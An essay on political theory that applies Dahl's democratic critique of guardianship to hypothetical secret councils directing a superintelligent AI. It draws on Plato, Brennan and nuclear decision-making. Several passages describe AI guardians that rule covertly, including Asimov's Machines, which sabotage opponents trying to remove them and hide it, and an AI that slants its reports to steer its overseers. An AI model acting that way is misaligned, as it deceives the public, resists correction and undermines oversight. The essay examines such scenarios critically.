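# The democratic case against rule by guardians, applied to councils that would oversee a superintelligent AI in secret

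## What a stewardship council would be, and where the idea of guardians comes from

A stewardship council is a small group of people who know that a superintelligent AI is protecting or steering humanity and who, in some versions, direct it. (A superintelligent AI far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task.) Everyone else is protected or steered without knowing it. The AI is called a guardian AI, and each council member is called a steward.

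The technology does not exist yet, but the political idea is very old. Political theorists use the term guardianship for rule by a minority that is not answerable to the people it rules, on the ground that it knows the public good better than they do and will pursue it. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the fullest modern critique of it. His *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) has two chapters on guardianship, the second of them a critique, and *On Democracy* (1998) describes it as the main rival that democratic ideas have always had. Advocates of guardianship can hold that every person's good matters equally and still deny that ordinary people are competent to look after it. Plato gave the idea its classic form in Greece. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Santiago de Chile, Dahl also found it in Confucius, a century before Plato, and in Lenin's doctrine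 of the party as a vanguard with special knowledge of the laws of history.

A stewardship council would be a form of guardianship in which the rulers oversee a machine that may be wiser than any human ruler, and the public does not know it has rulers. Anyone judging such a proposal needs to decide whether the machine and the secrecy overcome the objections to guardianship or strengthen them.

### Plato's guardians

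In Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from about 375 BC, Socrates and his companions design an ideal city. The city needs soldiers, but soldiers strong enough to protect the citizens could also rob them. Much of what Socrates prescribes for these soldiers, whom he calls guardians, is meant to prevent that.

Selection starts in childhood. The founders of the city test the young guardians with hardship, fear and pleasure, and choose as rulers those who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. Women qualify on the same terms as men. Schooling begins with poetry, music and physical training, all of which the founders closely control. They doubt, for instance, that guardians should act dramatic parts, because one person can do only one job well and the guardians already have one. Benjamin Jowett, Plato's Victorian translator, describes that job in his *Introduction and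 Analysis* as "the care of freedom". At twenty the best pupils begin ten years of mathematics. At thirty a smaller group begins five years of dialectic, the discipline of reasoning about first principles, followed by fifteen years in military command and junior office. Those who succeed at every stage start to rule at fifty, taking turns.

This curriculum rests on the claim that ruling is a skill, like a physician's or a ship's pilot's, and that few people can master it. In *Plato and the Problems of Modern Politics*, Atanassow, Bartscherer and Bateman (2023) read the dialogue as basing philosophers' claim to rule on their grasp of what Socrates calls the idea of the good. Without that grasp, every other claim to knowledge, including any claim about the common good, is mere opinion. Socrates admits that he lacks it, so he and his companions cannot know whether philosophers should rule. Atanassow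 and colleagues conclude that Plato was expressing scepticism, whereas Karl Popper and many others took him to be writing a manifesto for epistocracy, the rule of the knowledgeable.

Plato's model is usable whatever he intended by it. On his account, only a perfectly good city can educate philosophers who owe it service as rulers, so a guardianship has to exist before it can produce its own guardians. Socrates says that if philosophers came to power in an ordinary city, they would send everyone over the age of ten out to the country and bring up the children afresh. The founders of a stewardship council would face the same problem, because someone who is not yet a properly chosen steward has to choose the first stewards.

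Besides training the guardians, Plato wanted them to live in a way that would not tempt them to prey on the other citizens. In *The Republic*, they own nothing beyond necessities, and none has a house or storeroom closed to anyone who wants to enter. The citizens pay them a fixed wage that covers the year's expenses and no more, and they live together like soldiers in a camp. They also hold their families in common, which Plato expected to stop them quarrelling over what is "mine" and "not mine".

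Plato's guardians live in public view. The citizens know who they are, pay them, and can look in their storerooms, whereas nobody could inspect a secret steward in that way. Plato's rulers do not hide that they rule, but they do deceive people and conceal some of their methods. They spread a founding myth, the "noble lie", in which god mixed gold into the souls of rulers, silver into those of soldiers and baser metals into everyone else's. They also rig the lottery that pairs off couples for breeding.

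### What a guardian needs, and what the ruled give up

Dahl took the idea of guardians from the ideal city and applied it to the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons. In the Santiago lecture, he set three requirements for a true guardian. Moral competence is understanding which ends a government ought to pursue. Instrumental competence is knowing how the world works, which courses of action are open, and what each would probably lead to. Virtue, an old word Dahl revived for the purpose, is the capacity and the will to pursue the public good rather than one's own.

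Suppose a guardian AI reports that it can stop an epidemic by closing one country's borders for three months. A steward needs instrumental competence to judge whether the closure would work, and moral competence to judge whether the lives saved are worth the lost harvests and separated families. A steward who has both but votes against the closure because her brother owns an airline there lacks virtue. The case for guardians requires the same people to have all three qualities at once. In *On Democracy*, Dahl grouped these qualities into two claims, one about superior knowledge of ends and means and the other about dedication, and insisted that proving the first would not establish the second.

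He also distinguished delegated authority, which the people who gave it can take back, from alienated authority, which they give away for good. A patient who follows her doctor's advice delegates authority, because she can still refuse the treatment. Under guardianship, Dahl argued, all authority to govern is alienated, because the people have no legal way to recover it when they see fit and can only resort to revolution. This is true even if the guardians govern superbly, since the distinction depends on whether people can take the power back, not on how well the rulers use it. A parliament that abuses its powers still holds delegated authority if the voters can throw it out.

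The lecture came from Dahl's book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, includes a passage from the book in which Dahl argues that most people may know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate a decision to experts. If so, they have in practice lost control of the decision without ever formally giving it up, and the system is really guardianship, despite its outward forms of democracy. He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons.

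A secret council would be a purer case of guardianship. Elections, parliaments and courts could continue while the most important decisions went through a body no voter had heard of. Revolution, the last resort in Dahl's account, would be unavailable, because people cannot revolt against a government they do not know they have. The word "alienated" fits only loosely, since it implies that the public once handed something over.

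### Guardians that are machines

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve ways the arrival of superintelligence might turn out. Conn (2017) summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In the scenario called "protector god", an almost omniscient and omnipotent AI maximises human happiness, intervening only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, even though the AI has most of the control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

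In another of Tegmark's scenarios, "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, with good or bad results depending on who controls it. A stewardship council in its strongest form combines the concealment of the protector god with the human controllers of the enslaved god. Conn also lists a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows runs society and that most people are glad to have. Rule by an AI therefore does not have to be secret, and anyone who wants secrecy needs a separate argument for it.

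Isaac Asimov had imagined hidden rule by machines much earlier. In his story "The Evitable Conflict", published in 1950 and set in 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines openly manage the economies of the world's four regions. Then the Machines start to make small errors that cause losses for people connected with an anti-Machine movement, the Society for Humanity. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, suspects that the Society is disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he proposes to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, and the Machines have extended that law to cover humanity. They have concluded that humanity needs them in charge, so they are taking influence away from those who would remove them. They hide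 this because the truth would provoke anger and resistance.

By the end, two people, Byerley and Calvin, know that the Machines govern the world. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an essay on the habit of deferring to algorithms, Sorota emphasizes that people whose plans the Machines wreck will never learn why, or how they might seek redress. Byerley is horrified at first, but Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future, which always depended on economic and environmental forces, and that the Machines at least manage those forces well. Her reply is the case for a guardian AI in brief, and it is stronger than it looks because the Machines do not have to be perfect, only better than leaving those forces unmanaged.

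There is no full proposal for a secret council, with a membership, a voting rule and a way to fill vacancies, in Conn's summary, Asimov's story, Sorota's essay or Dahl's lecture. Tegmark was cataloguing outcomes, Asimov was writing fiction, Dahl was thinking of generals and strategists, and Sorota of welfare offices and search engines. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, has written of a group of five stewards. The lack of a published plan would prove little, though, because people who seriously meant to found a secret council would have good reason not to publish.

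### Command, veto, or knowledge alone

A few trusted people could oversee a superintelligent AI with very different amounts of power. A command council chooses the ends and orders the guardian AI to find the means and carry them out. A veto council can block particular acts or switch the system off, but it cannot give orders, and otherwise the AI governs. A witness council has no formal power, and its members only know that the AI governs, as Calvin and Byerley do. The standard objections to guardians apply more strongly to some of these councils than to others.

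| | Command council | Veto council | Witness council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the ends | The stewards | The AI, within what the stewards let pass | The AI |
| Doubts about the stewards' competence | Apply in full | Apply to their ability to recognise a bad decision | Hardly apply; the doubts shift to the AI |
| Corruption | Orders that serve the stewards | Selling a veto, or a promise not to use one | Private profit from inside knowledge |
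| Capture by the AI | It can slant the advice behind the orders | It can slant the reports that would prompt a veto | It needs only their silence |
| Choosing and replacing members | Settles who rules | Settles who can stop the ruler | Settles who keeps the secret |
| Secrecy and lack of consent | Apply in full | Apply in full | Apply in full |

Moving to the right in the table, by giving the stewards less to do, helps less than a proposer might hope, because weaker councils tend to become stronger ones. Stewards who can veto each act can keep refusing until the AI proposes the one they want, which is close to giving orders. An off switch is cruder. If the AI is preventing wars and epidemics, switching it off could kill a great many people, so the better the AI does its work, the harder it is to use the switch for its proper purpose, though reckless stewards could still threaten to use it.

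Each witness also has the power to tell the public, without a vote or anyone's permission. If the AI's methods depend on secrecy, that power is effectively a veto. Its strength depends on whether people would believe the witness, and in a world where most people doubt that the AI exists, the witness may sound like a crank.

The bottom row does not vary, so reducing the stewards' powers does not address the public's side of the complaint. Openness alone would not settle the matter either. Sorota says of algorithms that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and the same is true of a council. A council that published every vote would still hold alienated authority if nobody outside could dismiss it.

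### The reference council

Because there is no full proposal to examine, this report uses an invented test case called the reference council. Seven stewards direct one guardian AI and make every decision by majority, so four votes are always enough. When a steward dies or leaves, the remaining members choose the successor, a practice called co-optation. The public does not know that the council or its AI exists.

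A council of seven is small enough that it could conceivably stay secret and large enough that no steward rules alone, but the exact number matters less than the council's other features. The stewards give orders, so they need everything Dahl required of a guardian. They also fill their own vacancies, so his worry about rulers who choose their successors "like the members of a club" applies to them. And people outside the council cannot correct the stewards, because they don't know the council exists.

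The reference council is a command council, so the objections apply to it in full. A proposer could fairly reply that a real design would be more careful. To support that reply, the proposer would have to change the feature that an objection targets and then check whether the council could still serve its purpose. For example, a council that the public could dismiss would no longer be secret, and its proposer would have to explain how the AI could protect people who knew about it.

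This sketch leaves open who picked the first seven stewards, how long they serve and whether the AI may refuse an order. Any real proposal would also have to settle these questions and what happens to the three stewards who lose a vote. In an ordinary government they could resign in protest, go to court or talk to a newspaper. On the reference council, if one of them resigned, the other four could choose the replacement. No court would know there was a case to hear, and talking to a newspaper could end the arrangement.

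## Testing the claim that a qualified few should rule

### The case for guardians

Someone proposing the reference council would probably begin by claiming that some people are better at governing than others, and that when enough is at stake, the better ones should govern. This claim has nothing to do with secrecy or AI.

Dahl stated the case for guardianship fairly before he attacked it. It starts from Plato's comparison of rulers with physicians and pilots, whom people already trust with their lives. If people leave matters of survival to experts, an advocate of guardianship can ask why they should govern themselves. The advocate can add that parents decide for their children because children misjudge their own interests, and that adults also misjudge theirs, as their later regrets show.

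In Santiago, Dahl said that nuclear weapons gave advocates of guardianship a better example than almost any other subject, because few policies are so complex and none could harm so many people. He also declined to make the easy reply that brutal and inept regimes have often claimed to be guardians, because he thought democratic ideas would look inadequate too if people judged them by what had happened in their name.

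The advocate's other argument is that ordinary voters are worse than most democrats admit. The political philosopher Jason Brennan has made the best-known modern version of this argument.

### Brennan's argument about voters

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks readers to imagine three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory. The third is made up of Christians who convict the defendant for being a Muslim. Hardly anyone thinks a state should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty.

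He uses the juries to derive what he calls the competence principle. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made incompetently by a generally competent one. A jury's excellent record therefore does not excuse a case it decided incompetently. A correct result does not excuse an incompetent decision either. A doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor reads in a bowl of alphabet soup has wronged the patient, even if the drug works.

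Brennan then applies the principle to elections. Voters decide who will control the police and the army, and people who voted the other way cannot opt out of the result. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter has one *n*th of the legal power over everybody else. Brennan asks what entitles an ignorant or irrational neighbour to even that tiny share. He argues that people have a basic right to govern themselves but not to govern others.

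His remedy is to restrict the vote to citizens who can demonstrate competence. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) describes several similar schemes. A state could make voters pass an exam, or give extra votes to the better educated, as John Stuart Mill proposed. It could let a council of people who have passed a test strike down laws but not make them. In a scheme called the simulated oracle, people who pass the test also vote on behalf of those in their demographic group who failed.

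Brennan's proposals keep elections and are much milder than guardianship. He calls Plato's philosopher-kings an extreme form of epistocracy. He also concedes that epistocracy may be unjust, since qualified people could reasonably object to the way it distributes power. He claims only that it is less unjust than letting everyone vote.

More importantly for a stewardship council, Brennan's argument gives nobody a right to rule. In a 2011 comment on the economics website Econlib, he distinguished an "authority tenet", that expertise is a reason to give someone power, from an "anti-authority tenet", that incompetence is a reason not to make others accept someone's power. His argument relies on the second.

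The case for the reference council depends on the authority tenet. The competence principle would constrain the council by requiring its stewards to decide competently every time. If four of them closed a country's borders after only skimming the guardian AI's report, they would wrong everyone inside those borders, and those people would have no way to find out.

Other critics dispute the premise that voters are incompetent. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that Brennan has not shown current voters to be incompetent in the relevant way, and that his remedy repeats the injustices he finds in democracy. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision, and that sound political parties would make the voter's job easier. According to Warnke's review of *Controlling the Sword*, the political scientist Bruce Russett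 studied public opinion on national security and concluded that the public has enough information to answer the key questions.

But if voters are as bad as Brennan fears, Kogelmann points out, good reasoning and a knowledge of social science would not be enough to make them competent. A clever, well-informed electorate could still vote for racial segregation, or vote to take the property of people who cannot vote. Competence therefore has to include knowing which policies are morally permissible and being motivated to act on that knowledge. Kogelmann starts from an epistocrat's premises and arrives close to Dahl's three requirements for a guardian: moral competence, instrumental competence and virtue.

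### Moral questions about the bomb

Dahl began with moral competence, and asked what somebody in charge of nuclear weapons would have to decide.

- Could a nuclear war ever be justified? The Catholic bishops of the United States, in a pastoral letter of 1983, could imagine no situation that would justify starting one.
- Is deterrence permissible? It prevents a war by threatening to fight it. Some of its opponents thought no risk of nuclear war acceptable and wanted to disarm unilaterally. Its defenders replied that disarming would itself be dangerous and would probably end in Soviet domination.
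- When, if ever, should a government use the weapons? The bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones.
- What may it aim at? Military targets sound more acceptable than cities, but in a German war game in 1962 between 10 and 15 million people notionally died although the planners had chosen only military targets.
- When would it be better to surrender? Dahl called this forbidden territory. A social scientist who tried to study how wars end at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, found that his colleagues did not welcome the subject.

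A physicist can work out how far the blast from a warhead will reach, but she can't work out from her training whether a threat to kill a million people is acceptable if it probably prevents a war. The moral and technical questions are also hard to separate, because whether it is right to use one small weapon depends partly on how likely the other side is to reply with large ones.

Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspected that specialising might weaken what moral ability they had. He quoted Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command, who described much strategic debate as a ritual for convincing opponents that America was serious. Schaefer (1986), reviewing *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished between letting better-informed people take some decisions and crediting them with better moral judgement,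 which turns everyone else into "political children".

The most direct reply comes from the legal scholar Nikolai Shaveko. In *The Democracy and Substantive Justice* (2024), he reads Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* as arguing that no one is an expert on morality because there are no objective moral truths. Shaveko answers that if such truths exist and people can discover them, some people will be better at it than others, as in every other field. He thinks philosophers who work on moral problems have an obvious advantage over voters with neither the time nor the motive to think about them. He adds that even if there were no moral truths, it wouldn't follow that majorities should decide.

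Shaveko is probably right that some people are better moral judges than others, but the argument in Dahl's lecture does not depend on denying this. It needs only the weaker claim that expertise in weapons is not expertise in morals, which the five questions support well. Shaveko also does not argue for guardianship at this point. His moral philosopher helps people sort out their inconsistent beliefs, but doing so gives the philosopher no right to impose conclusions on them. A council of weapons experts or AI engineers therefore fails on this ground, while a council of unusually good moral judges might not, though its members would still need to know which policies work.

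### What the specialists missed

Specialists have a better claim to instrumental competence, and Dahl accepted that some decisions need knowledge most people will never have. But he doubted that such knowledge amounts to the ability to govern. A person who learns a great deal about one subject has to remain ignorant of many others. No single science combines an understanding of ends with a knowledge of means, and Dahl thought that anyone who claimed to have one would soon be embarrassed if tested on a dozen areas of policy.

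He also argued that expert advice depends on assumptions that no science has properly tested. For example, most people believe Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will, and plenty of experience supports it, but it isn't well validated. Someone planning for a nuclear crisis has to decide how far to believe it, and a degree in engineering doesn't settle that.

Dahl's main example was the multiple-warhead missile (MIRV), whose warheads can each strike a different target. The United States adopted MIRVs to make its launchers more destructive. The Soviet Union then did the same, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with one warhead each. Many critics had used common sense to predict the trouble from the start.

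He gave two smaller examples. In 1982 the warning centre of NORAD, the command that watches for missiles heading towards North America, still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Theother example was the "Football", the locked briefcase containing the coded messages with which a President can order a nuclear strike. The official responsible for it from the Johnson administration to the Carter administration later wrote that, as far as he knew, no President had kept up with its contents, although they changed constantly. Presidents could not open it either. Only some aides and the head of the White House military office had the combination, so if the man carrying it had suffered a heart attack on his way to the President, someone would have had to blow it open.

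Only the missile case supports the point about untested assumptions. The planners misjudged how a rival would respond, and people with less technical knowledge judged it better. The power supply and the briefcase are administrative failures that can happen in any organisation, and in the briefcase example the person left uninformed was the elected official. Three cases picked by a critic also can't show how often experts go wrong. A footnote to the lecture cites broader evidence, a 1980 review by J. Scott Armstrong of forecasting studies in many fields, which found that experts predicted little or no better than laypeople. That finding concerns prediction and doesn't show that laypeople could do technical work such as designing a missile.

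Dahl concluded that technocrats should be governed by others, and he quoted Georges Clemenceau, France's leader at the end of the First World War, on war being too important to leave to the generals. In *On Democracy*, he used an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". A defender of guardians can accept this and propose wise generalists who listen to experts. The missile case does not refute that proposal, but the proposal weakens the guardians' claim to rule, because generalists who cannot check what the experts tell them are in much the same position as the public.

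The critics could object to MIRVs because they knew about the decision. Dahl noted that nuclear planners' mistakes tend to stay hidden, perhaps until it is too late. Because the reference council would work in secret, nobody outside it could tell its stewards that they had misjudged something.

### Where expertise runs out

Better experts would make fewer mistakes of this kind, so Dahl added an argument that does not rely on such mistakes. Important policies involve risk and usually require giving up some of one good thing to get more of another.

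He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An unusual flu is on its way from Asia to the United States and will kill 600 people if the government does nothing. The government must choose between a programme that will save 200 people and one that has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The programme that saves 200 people for certain and the one with a one-third chance of saving 600 save the same number on average. Which is better depends on how the person choosing feels about risk. Let *v*(*x*) be the value she puts on saving *x* people, with *v*(0) equal to zero. She should take the certain programme if *v*(200) is greater than one third of *v*(600), and the gamble if it is smaller. If she values each additional life equally, the two programmes are equally good. An epidemiologist can estimate the one-third chance,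 but has no special authority to decide how much she should value each outcome.

Most people choose the certain programme when the choice is worded that way. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people will certainly die or there is a one-third chance that nobody will, most choose the gamble. Dahl stressed that sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

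This result is awkward for guardians, but no more than for voters, who also switch. A careful council could ask to see every choice in both forms, which would be harder to arrange for an electorate. The danger comes more from whoever writes the briefing, because a guardian AI that reported "200 saved" could change four votes without telling the stewards anything false.

Dahl's second, harder example compares two nuclear strategies. An all-or-nothing strategy offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, practically everyone in the United States will die. A damage-limiting strategy offers a considerably smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

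He gave no probabilities, so suppose that the chance of war is *p* under the all-or-nothing strategy and *q* under the damage-limiting one. Expected deaths, as a share of the population, are then *p* and *q*/4. If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent, expected deaths are 10 and 7.5 per cent, so the damage-limiting strategy looks better. If *q* is 50 per cent, expected deaths under that strategy rise to 12.5 per cent, and it looks worse. There has been no series of nuclear wars from which anyone could estimate *q*.

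Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure. Survivors can rebuild after a quarter of the people die, but if everyone dies, the country also loses its future, and someone might reasonably consider that ten times as bad rather than four. If total loss is *L* times as bad as losing a quarter of the people, the damage-limiting strategy is better whenever *q*/*p* is less than *L*. The table keeps *p* at 10 per cent.

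| Chance of war under the damage-limiting strategy (*q*) | Better strategy if total loss is 4 times as bad | Better strategy if total loss is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Damage-limiting | Damage-limiting |
| 50% | All-or-nothing | Damage-limiting |
| 80% | All-or-nothing | Damage-limiting |

Specialists can argue about *q*/*p*, mostly by guessing. *L* is a moral judgement, and in the lower two rows it decides the matter.

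Specialists could help with a choice like this by narrowing the range for *q*, or by finding another strategy that made war both less likely and less deadly, so Dahl went slightly too far when he said that it could have no expert answer. His more careful claim in *On Democracy*, that evidence is necessary for these decisions but never sufficient, is hard to fault.

This argument doesn't yet show that the public should choose *L*, since a majority has no special knowledge of it either. For that conclusion, Dahl also needs the premises that everyone's good counts equally and that adults are normally the best judges of their own good unless somebody shows otherwise. An advocate of guardianship has to overturn the second premise.

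### Power and self-protection

Even people with excellent judgement might use it for their own benefit. Dahl relied on the English historian Lord Acton, who wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. *On Democracy* also cites some experienced politicians who thought much the same, including Benjamin Franklin, who warned of ambition and avarice. Elected officials abuse power too, but they face voters and other political controls that guardians do not. Dahl thought the record of modern authoritarian rulers supported Acton's view, though he called it a practical judgement and not a law.

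In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), which Dahl quoted in Santiago, Mill argued that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they have the power to protect themselves, and use it. British workers had no vote at the time. As Dahl recounts, Mill thought Members of Parliament saw questions about labour only as employers did, though he did not accuse them of deliberately sacrificing the workers' interests.

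Mill's argument therefore applies to honest rulers too. Seven stewards with no private interest in an epidemic could close a border and overlook the seasonal workers who cross it to earn a living, because none of the stewards had ever met such a worker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Mill's point as being that giving people a vote forces decision-makers to take their interests and opinions into account.

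Mill is a slightly awkward ally for Dahl, since his proposal to give some people extra votes makes him an epistocrat on Kogelmann's definition. But everyone would still have at least one vote under that scheme, so a person can share Mill's enthusiasm for educated voters and still reject guardians.

Shaveko accepts that rulers are unlikely to stay honest if nobody controls them, but denies that the public has to be the one to do it. A state could screen its rulers for character, as it already does with judges, or divide them into separate bodies that check one another. Voters aren't reliably virtuous either. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino, in which all the other residents of an apartment building vote to make the ground-floor resident pay for repairing the lift. The bill is unfair even though almost everyone voted for it.

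This reply succeeds against Acton, because the need for a check does not mean that voters must provide it. It is less effective against Mill's argument. Two bodies of employers could stop each other from stealing and still overlook the same workers. The man on the ground floor needs some protection from his neighbours, such as a rule against unfair charges and a court to enforce it, but he would be no safer without a vote.

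Shaveko also admits that a divided elite might still conspire. The reference council is a single body that picks its own members, so it lacks even that division. To use his argument, a proposer would have to add another body with its own information and enough power to stop the stewards.

### Comparing the worst and the best

Dahl closed by comparing the two systems at their worst and at their best. He said an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian government is an abomination. A cautious person might follow the minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought this rule, applied to the twentieth century, counted heavily against guardians.

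This is a good argument in ordinary politics because voters can dismiss a dreadful government. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, the subject Dahl was discussing, because an elected government can also start a war that kills nearly everyone. Someone proposing a guardian AI will say that humanity could destroy itself without one. If the worst outcome of democracy is extinction, the minimax rule no longer clearly favours democracy. It doesn't favour the council either, because stewards could cause extinction by giving a bad order.

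When the worst outcomes of two systems are equally bad, the choice between them depends on how likely each is to go badly wrong, which the minimax rule ignores. Bagg's argument in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* still works in that case. He defends democratic institutions as the least dangerous ones available because a single class, group or individual is least likely to capture them. To answer him, someone proposing such a council would have to explain why a system in which four people control everything is harder to capture than one in which power is spread among millions.

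Dahl argues that an ideal democracy is still better than rule by ideal guardians, because it gives everyone, and not only the guardians, the freedom to take part in making the laws they live under. Brennan would object that a vote is also power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. Someone who cares little about having a tiny share in making the laws might gladly give it up for better ones. Dahl has identified something that people lose even under excellent guardians, but he hasn't shown that better government could never make up for the loss.

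His last argument was that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. He compared guardianship to paternalism in private life, which we reject because it stops adults from developing their moral abilities.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Estlund notes, the right against paternalism depends partly on competence. Interference is sometimes permissible if someone is bad enough at a range of decisions and an outsider is good enough at avoiding serious errors. A defender of guardians will say that voters are that bad at decisions about nuclear weapons and that guardians are that good. The argument from learning also applies to most of politics but poorly to irreversible catastrophes, because people have to survive a mistake to learn from it. An electorate that chooses a reckless finance minister can choose better next time, but it may not survive a full nuclear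 war. A proposer could use this point to defend a council with power over only a few irreversible decisions, but the reference council has no such limit.

### Imperfect guardians and imperfect voters

Shaveko thinks the dispute depends largely on whether an incompetent public is worse than a dishonest elite. On that view, Dahl has shown only that guardians would be imperfect, which everyone knew, and voters are imperfect too.

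This argument has some merit, since voters don't know the right value of *L* and also misjudge foreign rivals. But Dahl concluded only that no adults are so clearly better qualified that they should have "complete and final authority" over the government. Some people can be better qualified without meeting that standard. Doctors, for example, are better qualified than their patients, but patients can still refuse treatment.

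Shaveko answers that members of the medical profession, not the public, choose who may call themselves doctors, and that some psychiatric patients cannot refuse treatment. He also quotes the political theorist J. L. Martí, who wrote that we may be unable to find the wisest 0.1 per cent but can certainly find the most ignorant 10 or 20 per cent. These are fair points against the idea that only voters can recognise competence, but they are better arguments for licensing officials, or for Brennan's voting exam, than for guardians. Excluding the most ignorant 20 per cent would leave 80 per cent of people with a vote, whereas the reference council has only seven members.

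A defender of guardians might give up the argument from wisdom and say instead that some decisions are too urgent for the public to make. Nuclear weapons are an example. According to van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, launch decisions generally belong to one president or prime minister, checked at most by a handful of mostly military officials. The de facto guardianship that Dahl described in 1985 therefore still exists. The usual justification is that a ballistic missile arrives within minutes, leaving no time for debate.

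Van Buuren finds that extreme urgency applies only to retaliation. According to a 1985 American estimate, Washington could have taken two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union had attacked Europe. Much of the secrecy and the concentration of power in one leader follows from assumptions about deterrence that governments could change. Even if they did, nobody could recall a missile or hold a vote while it was in flight, and the people it would kill abroad would have no say in the decision.

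If an attack left only minutes to respond, a guardian AI might have to act before any public could debate the response, and perhaps before seven stewards could meet. That would justify emergency powers for those minutes, but not letting the stewards close a country's borders for three months while keeping secret who made the decision.

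## Asking whether a superintelligent guardian escapes the critique

Most of Dahl's objections to guardians concern the limits of human knowledge and character, and a guardian AI might have none of these limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might know what Dahl thought no human guardian could, and that the case against guardianship would then depend on the remaining objections.

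### Dahl's requirements, applied to a machine

A superintelligence would have instrumental competence almost by definition, and the stewards could confirm part of this by checking whether its forecasts came true.

But superior knowledge is knowledge of a particular subject, and somebody has to recognise it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jäger's definition of authority, under which something is an authority for a person if she correctly believes that it knows more than she does in a given field at a given time. An AI can therefore be an authority on how a virus spreads without being one on whether stopping it is worth a lost harvest. The public have never heard of the guardian AI, so on this definition it would be an authority only for the stewards.

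Moral competence is harder to settle. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that a machine could have more of it than any person. (He was a visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay.) Nearly every past society routinely persecuted or tortured people, he writes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Few people spend long working out what is right, whereas an AI could do so before every decision. He would hand over most high-stakes decisions once an AI showed no hidden motives, a talent for philosophy, a willingness to revise its values, stable preferences, enough intelligence, and a record of good decisions in lesser matters such as running a company.

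He suggests finding out whether an AI has a talent for philosophy by asking professional philosophers or designing a benchmark, but his own example shows how little that might establish. One theory of population ethics ranks possible futures by their total welfare, and another counts an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. He estimates that the best future on the second theory might have about 1 per cent of the value it could have had on the first, while the best future on the first might be bad on the second. An AI that picked the wrong theory would lose almost all the value the future could have had, and its examiners could not tell, because they disagree about which theory is right. He concedes that ethical answers are harder to verify than those in many other fields, though he thinks the problem is far from hopeless.

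This kind of disagreement casts doubt on the idea of moral expertise. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that when reasonable people differ so deeply about values, everyone should be uncertain what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and whether any reliable method would find it. Nobody can be an expert if there is no right answer, and if there is one but no agreed method for finding it, an expert might exist but nobody could identify her. Either way, a ruler cannot justify an order simply by proving it correct, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap".

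One reply is that much of the disagreement will disappear as people learn more. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts wide agreement on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, but much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, which people can settle for themselves. But a stewardship council would rarely face either kind of question. Closing a border to stop an epidemic, for example, means weighing some people's lives against other people's livelihoods, and one answer has to apply to everyone.

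Another reply is that an AI could act well without knowing which moral theory is true. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each theory by how likely it is to be right and then picks the act with the highest weighted score. Suppose the border closure scores +10 under one theory because of the lives it saves, and −20 under a rival theory because it sacrifices a minority who never agreed to it. If the first theory has weight *w*, the closure scores 10*w* − 20(1 − *w*), which is positive only if *w* is more than two thirds. The AI can do the sum perfectly, but somebody has to choose *w* and decide that the two theories' scores belong on one scale, and those are moral judgements too.

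An AI could in principle have any degree of virtue, Dahl's third requirement. Bentham's Bulldog argues that engineers can build an AI with moral aims in mind, whereas no moral aim guided the evolution of people. He thinks current models are friendlier and more reflective than humans, though he accepts that sceptics will call this a facade. He would accept as evidence of good motives either consistent good behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved, or research that identifies its motives from its internal workings.

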